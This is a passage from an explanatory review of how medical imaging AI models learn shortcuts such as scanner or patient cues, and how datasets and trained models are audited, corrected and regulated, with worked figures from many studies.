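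The correction is a clear improvement, but the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is. All the external scores lay between 0.58 and 0.77, so guessing 0.68 every time would have been off by only about 0.06, although nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.68. The method is better than a fixed guess at identifying which models will do worst elsewhere, with the ECGs as the main exception. The close match for lung sounds is weak evidence because the 95% confidence interval for the external score runs from 0.38 to 0.81.

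The formula assumes that whatever a network learns from scrambled data is useless elsewhere. Ong Ly and colleagues tested this by running the scrambled-data networks on scrambled external data, where they averaged 0.52, close to chance. For ECGs the figure was 0.60. One condition in the ECG dataset is thickened heart muscle, which tends to produce larger voltages, and scrambling does not change their size. Some of what the formula subtracted may therefore have been a real sign of disease.

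The formula also assumes that the normal model relies on the acquisition cues as heavily as it could. If the disease is easy to see, the model may not use them. For example, a model that detects metal hips could score 0.95 at every hospital, but if a network scored 0.70 on scrambled versions of the same scans, the formula would predict only 0.75.

The method can also err in the other direction, because it misses any cue that scrambling destroys. For example, a hospital might place its left-right marker in a different corner for emergency patients, which changes the arrangement of the pixels but not their brightness. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest altering the images in other ways for such cases, such as covering the lungs when the task is to find pneumonia. They warn that the external score can fall below the estimate, as it did for COVID-19 and discharge summaries.

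Pooling datasets did not remove the bias. When the researchers added X-rays from the National Institutes of Health to the Boston ones, the scrambled score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 and the external score at Stanford fell from 0.73 to 0.69. This fits an earlier finding by Zech and colleagues that a network trained on images from two hospitals can learn to recognise which hospital an image came from.

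### Cues nobody recorded and cues no model uses

Data AUDIT and G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. The pneumothorax images had no labels for chest drains until a radiologist added them, although Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have found the drain automatically, before anyone trained a model. A recorded attribute can sometimes stand in for an unrecorded one, as image height did for the camera, so a high rank for the clinic is a good reason to inspect its images by hand. The audit would miss differences in device fingerprints between two scanners of the same model if the records gave only the model's name.

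Both audits also examine attributes one at a time, so they can miss attributes that predict the diagnosis only in combination. For example, one clinic might put a ruler beside every melanoma and no harmless moles, while another does the reverse, and both might see equal numbers of each. Neither the clinic nor the ruler would predict the diagnosis by itself, so both would have a utility of zero, but together they would determine it completely.

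An attribute that ranks high may be legitimate information, as age can be, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the ranking. A model may also ignore an available shortcut. Utility is a reasonable guide to which attributes to check first, and *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) gives some support for this. The study removed the linear trace of patient characteristics from the models' embeddings. Removing the characteristics most strongly associated with a finding generally changed the AUROC most, and the direction of this relationship held for 9 of 10 findings. Its strength varied, so the paper recommends re-estimating it for each group of patients.

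## Auditing the trained model

Auditing the dataset with a tool such as G-AUDIT shows which shortcuts a model could have learned. Auditors have to examine the model itself to find out whether it learned any of them. They can't tell just by reading a network's millions of parameters, so most methods change something, such as the image or the training procedure, and record the effect on the output.

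### Hiding the anatomy

If a model still detects lung disease after researchers black out the lungs, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mask of Truth* on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They removed the lungs from some copies of the images and everything except the lungs from others. They did each removal in two ways, along the outline of the lungs and along a rectangle around them, because a lung-shaped hole still shows the shape of the lungs.

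The table shows how well networks trained on ordinary X-rays detected pleural effusion in the altered ones (Sourget et al., 2024 preprint).

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lungs removed along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The networks did well on X-rays with the lungs removed, but no better than chance when shown only the lungs. This could be because the fluid in an effusion collects between the lungs and the chest wall, and may lie outside the lung outline. It is harder to explain why networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still scored at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple formula based on the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays reached only 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks had found more than those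 three facts in the rest of the image.

A radiology resident with five years' experience found 2 of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

Networks trained on X-rays with the lungs removed could only use the rest of the image, so their scores show that other cues were available, but not that an ordinary network relies on them. The first table is better evidence of this reliance, but ordinary networks were not trained on X-rays with a hole in them and may respond to the hole itself.

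The same tests showed no sign of a shortcut in networks trained on photographs of the retina. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues trained and tested networks on 1,345 photographs from three cameras, again in several versions.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
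| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

These results are roughly what one would hope for. Doctors compare the size of the hollow at the disc's centre with that of the whole disc, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. To test whether the networks used disc size, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs and left the healthy ones unchanged. The AUROC of the disc-only networks jumped to 1.0.

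The networks had evidently learned that a larger disc means glaucoma. Disc size varies between populations, so a model with this habit could do worse in some of them. Masking can't reveal such a cue, because it lies exactly where a doctor would look. (A disc cut out on a black background has a conspicuous size, so networks trained on whole photographs may rely on it less.)

### Changing one property

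The stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues used to compare several models also work on a single model. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* describes such a test of a model that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. The model had won a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. Researchers first tested it on more than 1,400 X-rays from the competition and more than 1,200 from an outside collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. It did well on both, which they took as a sign that it generalised to external data.

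The next test altered the images by rotating, flipping or inverting them, moving the marker, or adjusting the contrast, brightness and resolution. On the Atlas images, 57% of the model's estimates now had clinically significant errors, many of them large enough to change a diagnosis.

The hands were the same in both tests. The external test had presumably gone well because both collections showed their X-rays in much the same way, with the hand upright and the bones white on black. Hospitals don't always do this. Mount Sinai's archive, for instance, stored emergency X-rays with black and white reversed.

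The 57% combines all the alterations, but a hospital would need a separate figure for each. If rotation causes most of the errors, software that turns every hand upright would prevent them. A failed stress test also doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because a network that has never seen an upside-down hand may just fail to find the bones.

Stress tests cover only the changes that somebody thinks of and knows how to make. Moving a marker on an image takes seconds, but there is no simple way to make a 70-year-old's chest look 40 without changing anything else.

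### Varying how much a model relies on age

Brown and colleagues got round this difficulty by changing the network and leaving the X-rays alone. Their method, shortcut testing, works as follows.

1. The researchers give a network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. Both draw on the same internal features.
2. At each training step, the adjustment to those features is (adjustment for disease) + λ × (adjustment for age). A positive λ makes the features carry more information about age, a negative λ strips it out, and a λ of 0 gives ordinary training.
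3. After training, they freeze the features and measure how accurately a simple predictor can estimate age from them.
4. They also measure how much the network's rates of missed disease and false alarms change with patients' age.
5. They repeat this for many networks and check whether those that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

They trained 125 networks for each task, using 25 values of λ with five random seeds each. Several seeds are necessary because training is underspecified, and chance alone can change how strongly a network encodes age. Guessing the average age gave a typical error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. Ordinary networks for pleural effusion had an error of 11.9 years, so they had learned a little about age without being trained to predict it.

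In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less fairness. (For age, this reverses the published signs, which refer to the size of the error in predicting age.)

| Task and training data | Attribute | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age gap widened to 11 years | Age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
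| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The first three rows show that the method responds as it should when researchers strengthen or remove the link between age and disease. For enlarged hearts, some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary ones and just as accurate, so relying on race had brought no benefit.

The acne model showed several signs of using age as a shortcut, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on fairness. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its error rates varied by up to 53% per decade of age. Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut probably caused the unfairness, such as acne looking different in older people or the training data containing too few older patients with it. A developer who assumed a shortcut and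 removed age from the model would have left that cause in place.

The correlation was 0.18 for acne and 0.22 for effusion, and the two results differ mainly in falling on opposite sides of the conventional threshold of p = 0.05. The acne result is therefore better read as a lack of clear evidence for a shortcut than as evidence that there was none.

Shortcut testing shows whether there is a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm it does. It requires a record of the attribute being tested, and enough patients of every age to measure fairness reliably. Because it trains new networks, its result applies to a training procedure and not directly to the finished product a hospital has bought.

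### Generating the image that would change the answer

All of these methods start from a suspected cue, such as the background, brightness or age. Alex DeGrave had earlier examined the COVID-19 models, and he and his colleagues now wanted to find cues that nobody had identified in advance. They used counterfactual images, which are versions of a photograph altered just enough to change a model's output.

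DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five systems that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. Two were publicly available smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and the fifth imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. They described the audit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

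For each system, the researchers trained image generators to turn a photograph into two realistic variants, one that the system would classify as benign and one that it would classify as malignant. Comparing the variants with each other rather than with the original guards against quirks that the generator adds to every image. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing which variant was which. They recorded which one looked more like a melanoma and how the two differed.

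For all five systems, the most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. This is reassuring because dermatologists use it too. But the systems also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the whole photograph, which no one had reported before. Colour balance can depend on the camera and the lighting, so a patient might get a different answer with a different phone.

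A heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence the output, could hardly have shown this. It might mark the mole, but it would not show whether the mole's colour or shape mattered. Colour balance also affects every pixel, so its effect is not confined to a region that the map could mark.

How often the dermatologists noted a difference is only a rough guide to how much it affects the model's output. A change too subtle for them to see could change the output a lot, and a generator may tend to make changes that are easy to draw. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones, but even images this realistic may leave out a cue that the model uses.

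The method also requires the model itself, because the generator learns from the model's responses. Developers of several other skin systems declined to share their models, so DeGrave and colleagues couldn't audit them.

### Where the cue is, and in what form

Dermatologists can describe a change in skin texture, but radiologists can't point to whatever reveals a patient's race or scanner in an X-ray. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, present a method called OSCAR for locating such cues. It compares three networks:

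- the network under audit
- a baseline trained for the same disease on data in which the attribute, such as sex, is balanced
- a network trained to predict the attribute itself

For every test image, the researchers make a heat map for each network, divide it into small regions and rank the regions by importance. They take each region's median rank across the test set. If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts sex.

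Some resemblance is innocent, since all three networks look mostly at the chest. The researchers therefore use the baseline's ranking to predict the other two and keep only what it fails to predict:

e_audited = R_audited − (R_audited as predicted from R_baseline)

e_sex = R_sex − (R_sex as predicted from R_baseline)

Here R is the list of ranks. OSCAR's main measure is the correlation between e_audited and e_sex.

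Achara and colleagues tested it on 10,000 chest X-rays chosen so that, with only 50 exceptions, the women had a pleural effusion and the men did not. The correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another. The correlation fell towards zero as they replaced more of the data with exceptions.

A common check is to measure how easily sex can be predicted from a network's features. For the audited network, the AUROC was 0.92 with 50 exceptions and 0.91 with fully balanced data, even though this change in the data made a large difference to the network's behaviour.

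In photographs of faces, where the planted link was between sex and blond hair, the correlation became negative as exceptions were added. The researchers think this happens when a cue sits in one place, such as the lower part of the face, and that the cues to sex in a chest X-ray are more spread out, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow. That would also explain why their attempted repair, which reduced the influence of the suspect regions, worked for faces but not for X-rays. They judged the repair by accuracy in the group for which the network did worst.

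| Images | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet50 | 21% | 75% |
| Faces | InceptionV3 | 17% | 38% |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 26% | 30% |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 35% | 33% |

OSCAR requires someone to name the attribute and have it on record, though no one needs to see the cue. The images must also be aligned so that a given region covers the same anatomy in every patient. OSCAR would probably miss a cue whose position varies, such as a loose wire.

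*ShortKit-ML* looks for cues in a model's embeddings instead of its images. Its developers tested 12 of its detectors on artificial embeddings with a planted difference between two groups of patients.

| Planted difference, in standard deviations | Detectors that reported it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 to 8 |
| 0.8 or more | 8 |

The three detectors in the top row always raise an alarm, so requiring at least seven detectors to agree means requiring at least four of the others. This rule eliminated false alarms, but it would also have missed the planted difference of 0.2.

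The developers argue that disagreement between detectors shows how a model stores an attribute. In chest X-ray embeddings, simple linear classifiers could pick out sex but not race, while clustering and some fairness measures flagged both. The developers hypothesize that sex lies along one clear direction in the embedding and race is spread over many. If so, an auditor who used only linear classifiers might wrongly conclude that the embeddings contained nothing about race. The evidence for this hypothesis is thin, because one of the fairness measures that flagged race flags everything.

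### Automating the search

Choosing good stress tests takes time and knowledge of both medicine and software. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose them. The user tells their program, ModelAuditor, where the medical model will be used. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 image alterations to try. The program runs the tests and writes a report. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

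In one audit, the user told ModelAuditor that a prize-winning melanoma classifier would receive smartphone photographs from rural clinics. ModelAuditor found that modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier was also overconfident, and it did worse when the mole was not centred and close up.

A clinic that read only the written report, and not the numbers, would have underestimated the danger. The report warned that under typical clinic lighting the model "would miss every third melanoma", but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half. It was already missing 41% before the brightness was changed.

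To check the findings, Kuhn and Buettner ran the classifier on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions. The classifier's AUROC fell by more than 15%. This is consistent with the audit but doesn't confirm it, because the classifier was trained on magnified images taken through a dermatoscope, while Fitzpatrick17k consists of ordinary photographs. The two kinds of image differ in so many ways that a large drop was likely whatever the lighting.

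ModelAuditor also recommends alterations to apply to the training images. Kuhn and Buettner retrained networks with these alterations for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images, then tested them on data from other sources. They report recovering 15% to 25% of the lost performance. If a model's AUROC had dropped from 0.90 to 0.80, for example, recovering a fifth of the loss would bring it back to 0.82. Elsewhere they write that the retraining recovered most of the loss, but their figures don't support that. AutoAugment, a standard set of alterations, helped less, and it reduced performance on skin images from an Australian clinic.

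Other language models can replace Claude, and a newer one might choose better tests and describe the results more accurately, but it would still choose from a catalogue of changes such as brightness, colour, focus and zoom. None of these simulates a hospital starting to send its sickest patients to a different scanner. Kuhn and Buettner accept that simulated changes can never be exhaustive, and recommend that hospitals keep monitoring a model after they install it.

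### Whether to require explanations before use

Some writers want explanations to be a condition of using medical AI. A post on The Health Care Blog called on regulators to focus on standards of explainability, so that clinicians can understand more than the recommendation itself. Roxana Daneshjou, who worked with DeGrave on the skin audit, told Stanford HAI that medical classifiers need "proper vetting by interrogating their reasoning processes". *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* says that counterfactuals can help people review or appeal a decision, as long as the changes they propose are medically plausible.

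The skin audit is good evidence for this view because it found cues that nobody had reported. But most available explanation methods are simpler, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that these simpler methods can miss a shortcut the auditor doesn't already suspect.

Researchers built models with a known fault. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as faulty if adding a tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if cues of this kind changed its answer less than 10% of the time.

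They then compared heat maps from the two kinds of network. For X-rays with a tag, they scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 across four types of heat map, but the sound network's maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor could easily have accused a sound network of using the tag. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for an auditor who knew about the blur.

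An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues say the maps gave no usable warning on these X-rays. Their numbers are slightly more favourable, since the faulty network's maps did differ from the sound network's for three of the four types. The similarity for those types was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But an auditor normally has no sound network for comparison.

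The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). "Warned" participants knew that the model might be using an irrelevant cue.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
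|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants who saw scores for named concepts rejected the faulty model, and that method works only if somebody has named the right concept. Among people without a warning, the explanations lowered the median answer for the faulty model from 4 to 3, which shows doubt but not rejection. Doctors judging X-rays might do better or worse than these participants did with dogs.

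*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied within the year that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to score every type of explanation on that task. A good score would show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not that a busy reviewer would notice it.

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers evidence both for and against using explanation methods to find shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues used heat maps made with a method called SHAP to show that their chest X-ray networks were using pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart, without anyone having to mark possible shortcuts beforehand. In the retinal photographs, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would wish, but did not indicate that the networks might be responding to its size. OSCAR extracts more information from heat maps by pooling them over a whole test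 set, but it needs a named attribute, so it doesn't answer Adebayo and colleagues' main objection. In *ShortKit-ML*, one of the three detectors that always raise an alarm is an explanation method.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test generated counterfactuals, so their results don't count against the kind of audit that DeGrave and colleagues carried out. For that audit, DeGrave and colleagues needed ten image generators, two dermatologists and access to the models. If a rule only required developers to supply an explanation, the developer of a glaucoma model could satisfy it with a heat map of the optic disc, without doing an audit of this kind.

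## Audit procedures for developers, hospitals and regulators

Auditors have many technical tests to choose from, but someone must also decide which failures to look for, who should look for them, and what to do about any they find. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for this. It combines a general framework for auditing AI with failure modes and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each. Unlike most tests, which measure how well a model can perform, the procedure aims to find the worst mistake it could make.

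Liu and colleagues count any wrong output as an error, as well as any right output that clearly came from a flawed process, since a model that works this way is likely to be wrong later. By this definition, a model that passes evaluation by accident makes errors even when it diagnoses patients correctly.

### From the intended use to a list of risks

The audit starts with a statement of intended use, which covers the disease, the patients, the setting and the people who will act on the output. The developer writes this statement, and the hospital checks that it matches what staff plan to do. The hospital also writes down the benefit it expects, such as faster surgery for hip fractures or fewer unnecessary scans. Hospitals can want different things from the same model, so an error that hardly matters at one may be serious at another.

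Auditors then map what happens to a scan before it reaches the model and what happens to the result afterward. They need clinical staff for this, who know which patients go to the portable machine and which doctor sees the alert. The mapping can reveal a hidden assumption before anyone runs a test.

For each possible failure, auditors score how severe it would be, how often it is likely to happen, and how likely staff are to notice it before it does harm. They combine the scores into a "risk priority number" and use it to decide what to investigate first. The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety. In their worked example, severity and frequency each ran from 1 to 4. If auditors multiply the two, as engineers usually do, a possibly fatal error that happens at most once in six months (4 × 1) gets the same score as a harmless one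 that happens several times a day (1 × 4).

Next, the auditors collect documents and data. They rarely get a commercial model's code, but they can do most of the audit if they can submit new scans and see the outputs. Liu and colleagues consider access to the full training data a low priority, because a model's errors on its training scans are weak evidence of its errors in use. But they want a datasheet describing where the scans came from and how the developer selected and labelled them. The datasheet is probably the most useful document for finding shortcuts, since it might show that one clinic supplied most of the scans showing cancer.

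### Looking for errors

Auditors begin with exploratory error analysis, looking for anything the model's mistakes have in common. This would quickly expose the hypothetical pneumonia model that detects only the portable X-ray machine, because all 90 of its false alarms came from that machine and all 15 of its missed cases came from other machines. But if use of the portable machine had matched the diagnosis perfectly in the test set, the model would have made no mistakes there, and the auditors would have had no errors to analyze.

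Auditors also measure performance in subgroups. Some, such as age and sex, are usually on record. Others depend on the task, such as patients with and without a chest drain, and somebody may have to label them by hand. Auditors can use the list of risks to decide which labels are worth the effort. Liu and colleagues treat a poor result in a subgroup as a lead to confirm in a larger sample. If auditors check 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about one to look different by chance.

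Adversarial testing covers stress tests and other attempts to make the model fail. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which DeGrave and colleagues found that the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a COVID-19 model. The methods for auditing datasets and trained models also belong at this stage.

### An audit of a hip fracture model

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to a model trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. It first compared the model with five radiologists on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. The model's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. At the chosen score threshold of 0.62, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. Its sensitivity of 95.5% and specificity of 99.5% were both higher than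 any radiologist's.

The model's lead depends partly on how the researchers counted doubtful answers. Readers could rate a fracture as certain, likely, unlikely or absent, and the main analysis counted only "certain" as positive. When the researchers also counted less certain reports of a fracture, the readers' AUROC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval that includes the model's score. The readers also knew nothing about the patients except that they had come to an emergency department.

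The researchers then tested the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with a fracture. The AUROC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result, so the model passed its external test by the usual standard. But at the preset operating point, it missed 10 of the 40 fractures, a detection rate of 75%. The sample was small, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 60% to 86%, is well below the 95.5% in Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that the drop would make the model clinically unusable at Stanford without a new threshold.

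AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if all the scores fall by the same amount. In the following invented example, a model scores ten patients at each of two hospitals. The second hospital's X-rays are slightly darker, which lowers every score by 0.20.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of patients with a fracture | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45 |
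| Scores of patients without one | 0.70, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.62 | 100% | 60% |
| Specificity at a threshold of 0.62 | 80% | 100% |

At both hospitals, the patient with the fracture has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 24/25. Lowering the threshold at Hospital B to 0.42 would restore the original sensitivity and specificity.

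At Stanford, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to detect about 97% of the fractures, and specificity fell to 87.8%. They chose this threshold on the same 81 X-rays they used to measure its effect, so the model might do worse on new patients. The hidden assumption was that a score of 0.62 would mean the same thing at both hospitals. Kelly and colleagues had already cited a chest X-ray model in 2019 whose specificity varied widely at a fixed operating point, although Oakden-Rayner and colleagues believed they were the first to report this behaviour in medical AI.

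In the audit, the researchers also examined the model's ten errors in the Adelaide comparison. Patients with abnormal bones were overrepresented among them, so the researchers searched all 400 X-rays for such cases and found six, with severe deformities or Paget's disease, a disorder of bone growth. The model was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% of X-rays overall. Six cases are far too few to establish the error rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%), but the result is a good reason to collect more before using the model on such patients.

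The model also missed a fracture in which the bone had moved so far out of place that a doctor would hardly overlook it. Heat maps suggested that the model relied on a curve along the inner edge of the bone, and in this patient the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve. The researchers say little can be concluded from a single case. An error like this could still make users lose trust in the model, because doctors may reasonably expect a model that outscores radiologists to catch obvious fractures.

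Subtle fractures were the only subgroup in which the radiologists had a higher AUROC than the model (0.982 against 0.964). There were just nine such fractures, but the result fits the earlier study of hidden stratification.

This is encouraging evidence that an audit can find problems that don't show up in an AUROC, but weaker evidence that a hospital could do the same with a product it has bought. The auditors had also developed the model, and Oakden-Rayner, who carried out the audit, had helped design the procedure. They had the model, its test data and its development records, much of which a hospital would have to request from the manufacturer.

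### What can follow a finding

Changing the threshold is the easiest remedy because it doesn't require retraining the model. It works when the scores have shifted but still rank patients well, as at Stanford. It doesn't help when the ranking itself has failed, as happens with the hypothetical pneumonia model on a ward where every patient gets a portable scan.

The developer or hospital can also narrow the model's intended use. Liu and colleagues suggest excluding patients with deformed hips if further monitoring confirms the problem. This works only if staff can recognise those patients before their scans go to the model. Excluded patients may also get worse care than everyone else, so the hospital needs a good alternative.

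Sometimes a hospital can change the images instead. If a model responds to left-right markers, technicians can put them in a standard position or software can remove them. Where none of this is enough, doctors can check every output, or the hospital can stop using the model. Stopping suddenly has risks if staff have come to depend on the model.

Developers can also retrain the model on data that include more of the cases it gets wrong. If they can't obtain new scans, they can give existing scans of those cases more weight or generate artificial ones. A substantial change may require another review by the regulator. Since training is underspecified, the hospital should also test the new version as if it were a new product.

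### Retraining to remove a shortcut

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares ways of retraining a model when the developer knows the shortcut and has a record of it for every image. In one experiment, the researchers selected chest X-rays so that 95% fitted a single pattern linking the patient's sex to pleural effusion. The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which means training the network more often on the rare combinations until sex no longer predicts the disease.

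Feature disentanglement changes the network as well. It splits the network's internal representation into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for sex, and training minimises

classification error + λ · D(z₁, z₂).

D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and is zero if they are independent. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The researchers tried several versions of D, including distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information. The table gives the AUROC on two test sets and shows how accurately a simple classifier could still read sex from z₁, where 50% is chance.

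| Training method | AUROC, no correlation | AUROC, correlation reversed | Sex read from z₁ | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

Rebalancing alone produced almost all the improvement in AUROC, so a developer who only wants better predictions might reasonably stop there. Disentanglement left less information about sex in the part of the network that detects disease, which could matter if another developer later builds on the model with data in which sex predicts the disease. Combining the two methods helped more on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern. When the correlation was reversed in those scans, the AUROC was 0.74 after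 ordinary training, 0.90 after rebalancing and 0.98 after both.

These methods deal with one known shortcut, and the model may still use others. The benefits were generally small when the correlation in training was only moderate, although some appeared at weaker correlations for sex than for the artificial cues.

A developer may not have a record of the shortcut for every image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a method that needs only a small set of images without the shortcut. A teacher network trains on this clean set. A student network then trains on a larger set that contains the shortcut, and is penalised whenever its predictions differ from the teacher's. The penalty applies to the intermediate layers as well as the final output, because some shortcuts affect the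 early layers most.

In the main experiments, the clean set was 20% of the data. The task was to detect pneumothorax, and the researchers added an artificial mark that matched the diagnosis perfectly in the student's images. The table gives the AUROC on X-rays from another institution.

| Added mark | Ordinary training | With a teacher | Ordinary training on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
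| Square in a fixed place | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Square in a random place | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

When the teacher guided only the final output, the student did much worse. On test images containing the fixed square, for example, its AUROC was 0.64 instead of 0.75. Even a teacher trained on 56 skin photographs substantially reduced students' reliance on the shortcut.

However, the clean set has to be almost free of shortcuts, because the student's results became noticeably worse when the noise or the fixed square appeared in only 5% of the teacher's diseased images. The developer therefore still has to know what to exclude. Boland and colleagues recommend focusing on the most conspicuous cues, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. The researchers added most of the shortcuts themselves, so the study does not show that a teacher would remove one that arose from a hospital's routine.

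### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months, so it was still a draft at the start of October 2026. Even final FDA guidance contains only recommendations, so this document does not require anyone to search for shortcuts.

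Developers must provide evidence about performance and safety. Boland and colleagues write that authorisation often depends on showing that a product is equivalent in practice to existing ones for the same task. They add that, in its 2023 guidelines on planned changes to AI devices, the FDA asks developers how they will deal with newly discovered bias and disclose it to users. A developer could answer that without having checked whether the model relies on a shortcut. The FDA (2026) also asked for comments in August on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, but this consultation created no new duties.

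Models that hospitals build for themselves may never face an external test, because the same hospital trains and uses them. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

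The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the law and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex I included medical devices when the law passed in 2024, so the later date is the relevant one for most imaging models. The 2026 amendments that postponed these dates were also meant to remove double regulation (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*). This could change how the duties apply to devices already covered by EU medical device law.

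Boland and colleagues say the Act requires tests and monitoring to identify and reduce bias. That goes beyond measuring an average score, but it does not clearly require developers to search for shortcuts. A developer could compare error rates between men and women, find no difference, and never discover that the model depends on the portable machine. Technical standards could specify how thorough the search must be, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament notes that the first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026 after two missed deadlines.

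### Local testing and monitoring

A hospital can audit a model without waiting for regulators. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers let each hospital run a model on its own scans before using it, and the Stanford result strongly supports this. The hospital can then set its own threshold and look for errors that depend on its machines and routines.

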